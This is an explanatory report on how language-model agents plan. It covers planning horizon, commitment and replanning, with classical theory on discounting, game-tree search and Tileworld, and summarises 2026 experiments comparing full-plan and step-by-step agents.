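# How AI agents plan: long or short horizons, fixed or flexible plans

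## Planning horizon and flexibility in an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by taking actions and using the results to choose further actions. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. A user might ask such an agent to repair a program or answer a question from a database, and the agent then searches files, runs commands or fills in forms until it determines that the work is done. Two design choices shape how it plans. Its planning horizon is the number of steps it works out before it acts, and its flexibility is whether it may change those steps once results come in. Both affect how often the agent succeeds, how much computing it uses and how well people can predict what it will do.

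### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say the scaffold includes the control loop, memory storage, the rules for retrying after a failure and the coordination of any helper agents.

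Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that people use these words differently. Chen and colleagues use "agent" only for the model and its prompting. Using it for the model and scaffold together suits a discussion of planning better, because the scaffold often determines when the model can plan.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop in symbols. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. When it chooses that action, its context is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all earlier observations and actions plus the latest observation. A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible action in that context, and in a language-model agent the model supplies the policy. If the task is to fix a bug, o₁ might be the bug report, a₁ a search through the code and o₂ the search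 results. The trajectory is the full record of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

A plan is a set of intended steps. It can be a numbered list in ordinary language, or a graph that shows which steps depend on which. Some scaffolds store the plan and give the model one step at a time. Others leave it in the context, where the model can follow it or drift from it.

### Two separate choices

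Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, define the two ends of the planning horizon for agents that answer a query q by calling tools. In full-horizon planning the model writes a complete plan P = (a₁, …, a_T) before the first action, with only the query to go on:

P ~ π(q)

In single-step planning it chooses one action, reads the result, then chooses the next:

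aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Intermediate settings exist too. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, let a model write up to five actions at a time.

Flexibility concerns what happens afterwards. An agent with a rigid plan carries it out as written, whatever the results along the way. An agent with a flexible plan may revise it when results differ from what it expected, and this revision is replanning. If step k goes wrong, the agent writes a new plan from everything it has seen so far:

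P′ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

The information on the right is what a single-step agent would have at that point. Otani and colleagues observe that the two kinds of agent differ in when they use feedback. Under eager monitoring, an agent reconsiders after every step, while under lazy monitoring it reconsiders only when something triggers it, such as a failed action. Commitment is how long an agent keeps to a plan before reconsidering, which for a rigid plan is until the end.

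Planning horizon and flexibility are easy to confuse because a common comparison tests an agent that follows a full plan without replanning against one that plans step by step and reads every result. The two agents differ in both horizon and flexibility, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. Otani and colleagues suspect that this is partly why full plans have a reputation for being brittle.

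A short planning horizon is also different from myopia, which means choosing what looks best now without weighing later consequences. An agent that plans one step at a time can choose that step because of what it will make possible ten steps later. The length of the horizon depends on what counts as a step. An agent might plan five phases of work in advance but choose the commands within each phase one at a time, so its horizon is long over phases and short over commands.

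### One bug, four ways of planning

Django, a framework for building websites, once had a bug that made email messages crash when the computer's name contained non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses fixing this bug as an example task. A model's plan was to find where the code puts the computer's name into the message, convert the name to a plain ASCII spelling, make sure ordinary names still work, and then apply the same conversion wherever else the email code needs it.

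Oota and colleagues did not let their agents run tests. An agent that could run them might test the conversion before applying it to the rest of the code. It might expect the test to pass, only for it to fail with a new error because another part of the program has already altered the name and the conversion cannot handle the altered form.

An agent with a long, rigid plan goes on to the next item on its list, copies the faulty conversion into the other places, and submits the result. Zhu and colleagues recorded a small case of this behaviour in a simulated task. Their agent tried to put a glass cup into an oven, received the reply that the oven was not open, and then issued the next command in its batch, which was to turn the oven on.

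With a **long and flexible** plan, the agent starts from the same list but replans when the test fails. It keeps what it learned about where the name enters the message, postpones the copying, and writes new steps: trace where the name changes, convert it before that point, run the test again, and only then look for other places. How soon it notices trouble depends on what triggers replanning. An agent that replans only after an outright failure would miss a test that passed for the wrong reason. Zhu and colleagues built a version with a wider trigger, in which the model writes down the result it expects from an action and the scaffold discards the rest of the batch if the actual result differs.

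The **short and flexible** agent never had a list. It made the conversion because that looked like the sensible next action, and after reading the error it opens the code that altered the name. It has no plan to repair, so it adapts at once. But when the test passes, it may stop without checking the rest of the email code, because it has no list to check.

An agent can plan over a short horizon and still be rigid. It chooses one action at a time but doesn't adjust to the results, so it runs the same test again or makes the same edit with slightly different wording. This behavior is unintended. Yao and colleagues found that their own step-by-step agent frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They used a 2022 model, PaLM-540B, so the frequency they observed is a poor guide to today's agents, but their finding does show that an agent can read every result without using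 it.

### Four common designs

**ReAct** is the common agent loop in which a model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Yao and colleagues introduced it in October 2022, changing the basic loop by letting the model write a "thought" as well as an action. A thought is added to the context and so influences what comes next, but it does nothing to the outside world. Some thoughts in the original paper contain plans, though the loop does not require the model to follow them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for ReAct's early results, attributing them to a close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems. Otani and colleagues still describe the loop as a common default for running tools.

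In a **plan-then-execute** design, a planner writes the full list of steps and an executor carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) notes that the executor can be a cheaper model, or ordinary code without a model. The plan is fixed unless the designer adds a replanner, which revises the remaining steps after each result or after a failure. Planning before acting is much older than language models. An early version for language models was Plan-and-Solve prompting (2023), which has a model write a plan for a problem and then work through it.

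In **hierarchical planning**, a planner sets subgoals and delegates each one to a worker. In Oota and colleagues' version, a top-level planner splits the task into two to four subgoals, ordered so that later ones can use the results of earlier ones. Lower planners split these again, to a depth of at most three levels, until each piece is a single tool call. For another Django bug, the subgoals were to reproduce the fault, find its cause, write the fix and check it. The agent worked out the concrete actions for each subgoal only when it got there, so an unexpected test result can change the details of a later subgoal without changing the outline. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager program sets subgoals for worker programs. HuggingGPT (2023) brought the idea to language models. Its planner draws up a graph of dependent subtasks and sends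 each to a specialist model, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026).

**Search** means considering several candidate plans instead of committing to one. The agents of Oota and colleagues write up to four competing plans and carry out each in a freshly reset copy of the environment. A judge model then picks the best attempt using criteria drawn from the task description. In the email example, one candidate might convert the name early and another late, and a failed test would count against only one of them. Search requires alternatives from the start, whereas replanning tries a second idea after the first has failed. Search also requires a safe place to try the alternatives, which is easy to provide when the agent can work on a copy of some code but hard when it has to message a customer. Tree of Thoughts (2023) searched over lines of reasoning before any action, and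 Language Agent Tree Search, from the same year, extended the approach to actions.

Real systems mix these designs. Del Rosario and colleagues describe planners that hand each step to a small ReAct agent. Names can also be misleading. Oota and colleagues call one of their designs "predefined" because its list of steps never changes, but its executor is instructed to treat each step as a hint and ignore it if the code calls for something else.

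### Other things called horizons

Several other terms sound like planning horizon and describe something different.

| Term | What it describes | In the email bug |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How many steps the agent works out before acting | A complete list, or one command |
| Task horizon | How many steps, or how much skilled human time, the task needs | Perhaps thirty commands, or an hour for an engineer |
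| Context length | How much text the model can take in at once | Whether all the relevant files fit |
| Memory | Whether information stays available at later steps or in later sessions | Whether tomorrow's session knows about today's failed fix |
| 50% time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time | No value for a single bug; it comes from many tasks of different lengths |

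An agent with a planning horizon of one can finish a task that needs hundreds of steps, provided each choice is good enough. Chen and colleagues stress that task horizon, context length and memory are also independent of one another. An agent with a short context can complete a long task if its scaffold summarises the work as it goes, though the summaries may lose a detail that matters later. A model with a very long context may still begin every session with no memory of the last one. The 50% time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability, and a high value does not show whether the agent planned far ahead or one step at a time.

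### Written plans and planning inside the model

The plans discussed so far are text, which people can read and a scaffold can store. A model might also plan without writing anything down, if the computation that produces its next word or action already accounts for later ones. When an agent edits one file without comment, for example, that computation may already account for the three edits that should follow. Researchers look for such planning in the model's internal activity because the transcript cannot show whether it occurred.

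A model can also write a sensible plan and choose its actions on other grounds. Yao and colleagues presented written thoughts as a way for people to inspect the basis of a model's decisions, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that the ReAct loop only describes a pattern of interaction and does not establish that the written reasoning "faithfully explains the computation behind an action". The written plan is evidence of what the agent may do, but someone still has to compare it with what the agent did.

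### Three senses of predictability

An agent is predictable in one sense if it reaches **the same outcome on repeated runs**. The outcome is the final state of the world, not what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent announces that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent mistake. An agent that breaks the email code in the same way every time is useless, but it has low error-incoherence and is quite predictable.

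Requiring an agent to repeat the same sequence of actions is stricter than requiring the same result. Two runs may both repair the bug, one by converting the name early and the other by changing the code that altered it. A user who only wants working email will not care which fix the agent used, but an engineer who has to review every change might.

Finally, an agent's **behaviour can match its stated plan**. Plan compliance measures how far a trajectory contains the planned phases, in the planned order, and no others. Oota and colleagues use a looser check that allows extra actions between the planned ones. They separately score how much of the plan the agent completed, because an agent can follow the planned order but run out of its allotted steps halfway through.

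People who write about planning and predictability often don't specify which kind of predictability they mean. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that writing the whole plan first makes an agent's trajectory highly predictable, because the sequence of actions exists before the agent uses any outside tool. Within a single run, this is true as far as the executor follows the plan. A second run may start with a different plan, however, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Following the plan also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the email example, the agent with the long, rigid plan did exactly what it had planned and spread a faulty fix through the code. Its flexible counterpart departed from its planned steps and had a better chance of ending with working email.

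## Theory: how far to plan and how firmly to commit

Researchers studied planning horizon and commitment long before anyone built an agent on a language model. They used small artificial worlds, where they could calculate the best behaviour and measure how far an agent fell short of it. In these worlds, the right horizon depends mostly on how accurately the agent can predict the effects of its actions. The right degree of commitment also depends on how much time or computation replanning takes.

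### Discounting and the effective horizon

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action. The agent tries to maximise a weighted sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps away has weight γᵏ. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic and considers only the immediate reward. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers use as the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

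The effective horizon is a rule of thumb, because the weights shrink gradually and never reach zero. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value, and one fifty steps away counts for about 0.5%. At γ = 0.99, the reward fifty steps away counts for about 61%.

An agent with too short a horizon may not gather information, because the downside is immediate and the benefit comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary reward-seeking planner with one that also values observations for reducing its uncertainty. In a simulated diagnosis task and a gambling task, the two behaved identically with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. With the longer horizon of γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on gambling.

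In this report, "effective horizon" always means 1/(1 − γ). *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term for a measure of how many trials an agent needs to learn a task, which does not involve a discount factor.

### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

For an agent that knows exactly how its world works, the only drawback of planning further ahead is the extra computing time. Most agents have to estimate how their world works from experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that such an agent can do better with a shorter horizon, even with unlimited computing time.

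"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor γₑᵥₐₗ is part of the problem and is used to score the agent. The guidance discount factor γ is used for planning, and the designer may set it lower to shorten the planning horizon. The agent builds an estimated model M̂ from n samples of each action in each state, finds the best policy in M̂ at γ, and follows it in the real world M. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's policy, both measured in M at γₑᵥₐₗ. Because a policy specifies an action for every state, the agent can respond to whatever happens. The analysis therefore covers how far ahead to plan, but not the loss from following a rigid plan.

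For non-negative rewards of at most Rₘₐₓ, which the agent knows exactly, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

planning loss ≤ [(γₑᵥₐₗ − γ) / ((1 − γₑᵥₐₗ)(1 − γ))] · Rₘₐₓ + [2Rₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²] · √[(1/2n) · log(2|S||A||Π_R,γ| / δ)]

The first term bounds the loss from planning with a γ below γₑᵥₐₗ. This loss can occur even with a perfect model, and the term falls to zero as γ rises to γₑᵥₐₗ. The second term bounds the loss from using an estimated model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the number of samples n increases. The bound is therefore usually lowest at some intermediate γ, which moves towards γₑᵥₐₗ as n increases.

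The set Π_R,γ contains every policy that could be optimal at γ under some transition probabilities. At γ = 0 it normally contains one policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every state, so the agent's errors about later states cannot affect its choice. Jiang and colleagues prove that the set can only grow as γ rises, until it includes nearly every possible policy. They compare this with overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve fits the random noise in a small sample.

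For example, suppose an agent can either take 20 points now or take a gamble with a 10% chance of bringing one point per step forever, starting at the next step. At γₑᵥₐₗ = 0.99 that income is worth 99 points, so the gamble is worth 9.9 and the agent should take the 20. But the agent doesn't know the odds and has tried the gamble only twice. There is a 19% chance that it won at least once, in which case it estimates the odds at 50% or more, values the gamble at 49.5 points or more, and chooses wrongly. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 values even a certain income at only 9 points, so it always takes the 20, which would be the wrong choice if the true odds were 50%. After a hundred tries, an agent that plans with γ = 0.99 would misjudge the 10% gamble only about once in a thousand cases.

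The bound is too loose to use as a practical guide. With γₑᵥₐₗ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 100Rₘₐₓ. In a world with ten states and two actions, with δ = 0.05, planning at γ = 0.99 needs about 270,000 samples of every action in every state before the bound falls below 100Rₘₐₓ. Planning at γ = 0.9 needs about 2,700. The bound is right that planning at the lower γ needs less data, but real planners get useful results from far fewer samples than it requires.

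Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, each with γₑᵥₐₗ = 0.99, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps. The best guidance discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps for a problem whose own horizon is 100. These worlds make short planning look unusually good because each action leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so an early choice soon stops mattering. An agent that looked only three steps ahead would do badly in a world with locked doors and distant keys.

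They found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. The planner, UCT, samples possible futures from the current state and chooses the action with the best average result. In RockSample, a simulated task in which a robot collects rocks of uncertain value, an intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward. The best depth grew as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

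Later work refines the rule. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon was longer when the agent had more data or gave more weight to correct prior knowledge of the world. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon from state to state, so the agent plans further ahead where its model is accurate and less far where the model's errors accumulate. Agents learned policies more efficiently this way than with the standard methods tested. For agents with accurate models, *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much performance an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon.

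### When deeper search gives worse moves

A game-playing program can look ahead with an exact model because the rules are built into it. Its errors come from its evaluation function, which gives a rough estimate of who is winning. The program examines its own moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a fixed depth, then uses this function to score the positions it reaches. It works back from those scores, assuming that each player chooses the best move available, a procedure called minimax. Around 1980, nearly everyone in the field believed that deeper search improved the choice of move.

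Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many game trees in which searching deeper does not lead to better moves. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n incorrect ones. The evaluation function's errors are independent of one another and equally likely everywhere. For almost every such function, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the program's chance of making a correct move tends towards m/(m + n), the chance it would have by choosing at random, as the search deepens. This happens because scores passed back through many levels become more and more alike, until all the candidate moves have the same score and the program has to pick one at random. A search that reaches the end of the game avoids the problem because it does not need estimates.

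In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau found that searching deeper led to worse choices in a playable game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. Players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the value of the last square decides the winner. Nau's evaluation function counted the remaining ones, a reasonable guide that becomes much more accurate near the end. With 14 moves left, a program that searched one move deep chose correctly 60.1% of the time when the choice mattered. At a depth of 12 moves, this fell to 50.1%, about the same as choosing at random.

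He then kept the moves and the evaluation function but changed how the board was filled, so that positions reached from the same parent tended to be similar in strength. In simulations of this version with 14 moves left, searching 12 moves deep raised the share of correct choices from 87.7% to 98.1%. The independence of neighbouring positions was therefore a more likely cause than a bad evaluation function. Chess resembles the second game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, and chess programs had improved by searching deeper.

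Searching further ahead can also hurt outside invented games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that there were situations where looking ahead hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games in which deeper search helps overall are likely to contain parts where it hurts. *Thinking Too Much* studies the same problem in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where a character that searches further responds later and may choose a worse route.

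### A plan going stale

So far we have assumed that the agent can respond to each new state. An agent that commits to a written plan has another problem, because events may depart from the plan before the agent finishes it. Suppose each step goes as expected with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Then all k steps of a plan go as expected with probability 0.95ᵏ, which is about 60% for 10 steps and 36% for 20.

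Replanning often keeps the plan fresh but uses up time. Suppose that writing a plan takes as long as C ordinary steps. The agent carries out k steps without checking the results, then writes a new plan from wherever it has ended up. Once a step goes wrong, that step and the rest of the batch achieve nothing. If p is the probability that a step goes as foreseen, the expected number of useful steps in a batch is

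p + p² + … + pᵏ = p(1 − pᵏ)/(1 − p)

and each batch takes k + C units of time. The best interval is the k that gives the most useful steps per unit of time.

| Cost of a new plan, in steps | Best interval at p = 0.95 | Share of time useful | Best interval at p = 0.99 | Share of time useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 steps | 88% | 4 steps | 95% |
| 1 | 6 steps | 72% | 14 steps | 87% |
| 5 | 12 steps | 51% | 30 steps | 74% |

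When surprises are rare and the planning effort C is small, the best interval between plans is close to √(2C/(1 − p)). For C = 1 and p = 0.95, this gives 6.3 steps. Because of the square root, the effort has to grow about fourfold before the agent should wait twice as long to replan. If planning took no effort, the agent should replan after every step.

This agent replans on a fixed schedule, so it wastes effort when the plan is working and responds late when the plan fails. Lazy monitoring, in which the agent replans only after a surprise, can do much better. If the agent notices every surprise immediately and without effort, and a long plan takes no more effort to write than a short one, it needs a new plan only once every 20 steps on average at p = 0.95. With C = 1, it then spends about 90% of its time usefully, compared with 72% on the best fixed schedule. An agent that misses some surprises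 loses part of this advantage.

Longer plans usually take more work to write. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents on scientific problems, gives a rule for how many steps to plan in advance. Suppose planning a step gains b if the step survives and loses c if it turns out to be useless. The agent should then plan the step only if its chance of surviving is at least c/(c + b). If c equals b, the chance must be at least one half, so when each further step multiplies the chance of survival by p = 0.95, the agent should plan 13 steps. If c is three times b, it should plan only 5. Under this model, more uncertainty can never lengthen the best horizon.

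The weakest part of this arithmetic is the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. In real work, failures cluster. If an agent misreads the bug report, every later step is wrong for the same reason, and if it reads the report correctly, most steps may go well. Suppose half of all plans rest on a correct reading and have p = 0.99, while the other half have p = 0.91. The average is still 0.95, but a 20-step plan now succeeds about 48% of the time instead of 36%. A plan that has completed ten steps successfully is also probably one based on a correct reading, so it deserves more commitment than a new plan.

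Other departures from independence make long plans look worse. Later steps usually depend on information the agent doesn't have yet, so they are less likely from the start to go as planned. One failure can also make the next more likely, as when the early ReAct agent of Yao and colleagues repeated its unsuccessful actions. But a surprise does not always ruin a plan. If the agent finds the faulty code in an unexpected file, the rest of its plan may still work.

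### Receding-horizon control

In receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, an agent plans many steps, executes the first few, observes where it is and plans again over a full horizon. For example, it might plan 20 steps and execute 6. At p = 0.95, the whole plan has only a 36% chance of surviving, but the first six steps have a 74% chance. The agent uses the other fourteen only to help it choose the first six well.

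How many steps an agent should execute before replanning depends on how quickly its plans become outdated and how much computation a new one takes. Its planning horizon, the number of steps it plans ahead, should depend on how far away the important consequences are. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) defines an effective planning horizon for a battery operator with perfect forecasts as the length beyond which planning further adds no profit. An operator that charges when power is cheap needs to plan as far ahead as the hours when it is expensive, but gains nothing from planning much further.

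Planning too far ahead can also do harm when forecasts are imperfect. *Certified World Models* (2026) tested a receding-horizon controller on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upwards. The controller's learned model had a predictable horizon of 82 steps, meaning its predictions stayed within a set error for that long. Performance was best with plans of 41 steps, and planning beyond 82 failed. For another version of the model, the figures were 78 and 156. The best plan was half the predictable horizon in both cases, but this ratio comes from one small task. The paper also calls its own test of the method inconclusive, because the predictable horizon did not outperform the best horizon found by trial and error.

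An agent with a short horizon need not be short-sighted if it can estimate how good its position will be at the end of the plan. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds such an estimate to the rewards of the planned steps. In a simulated task where an agent had to pass through gates safely, a five-step horizon did much better than a one-step horizon, but extending it to nine steps brought no lasting gain. The method works only as well as the estimate, a difficulty that Nau's game programs also had.

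An agent that replans often, starting afresh each time, may also switch back and forth between two plans that look almost equally good. It might walk a few steps towards one destination, turn round for the other, and reach neither. Some commitment to the current plan prevents this switching.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette presented a simulated world for studying how firmly an agent should commit to its plans. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles, tiles and holes, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear while the robot works, so the hole it is heading for may vanish before it arrives, and a better one may open nearby. The experimenter can control how fast the world changes and how the robot divides its time between thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the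 right way to reason about plans depends largely on the environment, so no single strategy would be best everywhere.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested commitment in a simplified version of Tileworld. They removed the tiles, so the agent only had to reach a hole to collect its points. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and how long the agent took to form a plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score as a share of all the points available. The agents ranged from bold ones, which finished their current plan before considering another, to cautious ones, which reconsidered after every step.

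When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, because they dropped holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones, while the bold agents kept walking to targets that no longer existed. When planning took less time, caution beat boldness over a wider range of conditions.

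The stale-plan arithmetic gives a similar pattern for a bold agent that carries out 20-step plans and a cautious one that replans at every step, with p = 0.95. If making a new plan takes as long as five steps, the bold agent spends 49% of its time usefully and the cautious one 16%. If it takes a tenth as long as a step, the figures are 61% and 86%.

Kinny and Georgeff also gave bold agents triggers for reconsidering, such as the disappearance of the target hole. Such an agent keeps its plan while nothing relevant changes and makes a new one only when it probably needs to. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change what it does next. It cannot know this without reconsidering, so in practice it needs a predictive sign that takes little computation to check.

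### Assumptions that language-model agents may not meet

Jiang and colleagues' agent estimates explicit probabilities from independent samples, and its errors shrink predictably as the number of samples grows. A language model has no table of probabilities for what will happen when it edits a file, and nobody can count the relevant samples it has had. Its errors may also be systematic. If it has learned an outdated version of a programming tool, it will make the same mistake in every plan until it reads the current documentation.

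Their agent also compares every policy and selects the one with the highest estimated value. Estimation errors then lead to bad choices, because the selected policy is often one whose value the agent has overestimated. A language model that writes a single plan makes no such comparison, so its long plans may suffer less from this kind of overfitting and more from the model not knowing what it will find. Agents that search over several candidate plans fit the theory better, because a judge has to choose among the plans using imperfect scores. Nau's theorem is harder to apply, because it assumes an opponent and independent errors, and most agents that repair code or fill in forms have neither.

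Unlike Tileworld, a code repository usually doesn't change while the agent thinks. When a coding agent's plan fails, the cause is often something that was already true but that the agent hadn't discovered. Kinny and Georgeff's agents could see the whole grid, so they could learn something new by reconsidering only if the grid had changed. An agent that is still learning how a program works can learn from reading each result even if nothing has changed, a benefit that the Tileworld comparison leaves out. An agent that books travel or answers customers is closer to Tileworld, since prices and requests change while it works.

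The effort needed to reconsider is also different. The Tileworld agents either spent time on a new plan or acted. A ReAct agent calls its model before every action, so it can reconsider in the same call by generating some extra text, although that text stays in the context and may influence later steps. Finally, a bold agent in these simulations carries out its plan exactly, whereas a language model may drift from its plan without deciding to replan, so instructing it to commit does not guarantee that it will.

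## Experiments on how many steps to plan ahead

Researchers can easily vary how far ahead a language-model agent plans while keeping the model, tools and questions the same. Two studies from 2026 did this and got results that seem to conflict. In one, agents that chose one step at a time were about as accurate as agents that wrote a full plan. In the other, choosing one step at a time led agents to make early mistakes from which they seldom recovered.

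### Full plans and single steps

Otani and colleagues compared full-horizon planning with single-step planning on questions that an agent answers by looking up facts. In a full plan, the agent can refer to results that don't exist yet by naming, for example, the output of step 2 as the input to step 3. The full-horizon agent used lazy monitoring and replanned only when a tool call failed.

The questions included 929 from KQA Pro, which draws on the public database Wikidata, and 1,115 from GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ, which draw on the older database Freebase. Another 1,000 tasks each contained one to five questions from HotpotQA, whose answers come from Wikipedia articles. Otani and colleagues ran four models three times on each question. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-A22B are standard models, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.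 Both kinds of agent received the same tools, the same ten worked examples of similar questions, and a limit of 30 tool calls.

One example question is "Which company has more employees, Google or the parent company of Instagram?" The agent needs four tool calls to find Google, find Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the two companies. The depth d of a question is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each depends on the one before. Here d = 3, because the agent has to find Instagram before its parent company, and the parent company before it can make the comparison. Breadth is the number of calls divided by the depth, which is 4/3 here. An early error can ruin more of the later steps when a question is deep. If the question is broad, the agent also has to keep track of separate branches.

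Single-step planning was not consistently more accurate. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models and the range of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) they used.

| Questions | Accuracy with full plans | Accuracy with single steps | Input tokens with single steps, as a multiple of full plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86.2% | 85.9% | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| GrailQA | 77.4% | 73.5% | 1.6 to 3.6 |
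| WebQSP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 3.1 to 3.7 |
| GraphQ | 65.2% | 60.3% | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| HotpotQA tasks | 56.0% | 58.3% | 1.4 to 1.9 |

In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the accuracy of full plans and single steps was within three percentage points. The largest gaps went in opposite directions. Gemini-3-Flash was 17.2 points more accurate with full plans on GraphQ, while Qwen3 was 9.8 points more accurate with single steps on the HotpotQA tasks.

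Otani and colleagues report that full plans use two to three times fewer tokens than single-step planning. A single-step agent sends the tool descriptions, worked examples and history to the model before every call, so full plans save most on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools. The saving in money can be smaller, because the model usually writes more output tokens when it makes a full plan. For GPT-4.1-mini on the HotpotQA tasks, single-step planning used 44% more input tokens but only a fifth as many output tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the single-step agent costs 24% more. Of the two reasoning models, only GPT-5-mini wrote less with full plans according to the paper's figures, although Otani and colleagues say that both did.

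Greater depth and breadth made both kinds of agent less accurate, usually at similar rates. On KQA Pro, however, greater depth hurt GPT-4.1-mini more when it planned one step at a time, even though it could then read every result. Raising the depth by one standard deviation cut its odds of a correct answer by about 59% with single steps and 48% with full plans.

The single-step agents often repeated calls that had already failed. On the HotpotQA tasks, Gemini-3-Flash made the same call more than once in 45.5% of tasks with single steps and 5.9% with full plans. When the search tool could read only one document instead of ten, these figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. In one task, the agents had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger or the director Barbara Albert was also a writer and producer. After several failed searches about Schlesinger, the single-step agent repeated the same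 search, while the full-horizon agent turned to Albert and reworded its query. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan makes the model change its approach. GPT-5-mini also repeated calls often, but its accuracy hardly suffered, and the two standard models rarely repeated a call with either method.

Otani and colleagues let the full-horizon agent replan, so they didn't confound horizon with flexibility as earlier comparisons had. But their main comparison doesn't include a full-horizon agent that can't replan, so it doesn't measure how much of the earlier gap came from poor recovery. Their two agents also differ in both how far ahead they plan and how often they check results.

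### Myopic traps

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treated answering a question as a walk through a knowledge graph, a network of links between people, places and things. The agent starts at something named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph that contained a route to the answer. Following a given link always led to the same place, so failures could not be due to missing facts or chance.

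The researchers kept the model fixed and changed how the agent chose its next link. Single-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the best scores so far. Lookahead simulates two steps along each link and takes the link with the best total. FLARE, the researchers' method, simulates 16 routes of up to three steps and has a language model judge each route as a whole. It uses those judgements to value the first link of each route, follows the best link and plans again. This is a form of receding-horizon control.

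A high immediate score can mislead the agent. Suppose it must find the capital of the country where the Danube rises. From the Danube, a link labelled "capital cities on its banks" looks promising because the question mentions a capital, but it leads to Vienna and Budapest. The right link leads to the river's source in Germany, and the agent reaches the German capital only one step later.

Wang and colleagues call such a link a myopic trap. Its immediate score is among the best, but after following it the agent either cannot reach the answer or must take a much longer route than another link would have offered. They identified the traps from the graph before running any agent, and made sure each question also had a safe first link.

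| Method | First choice was a trap | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

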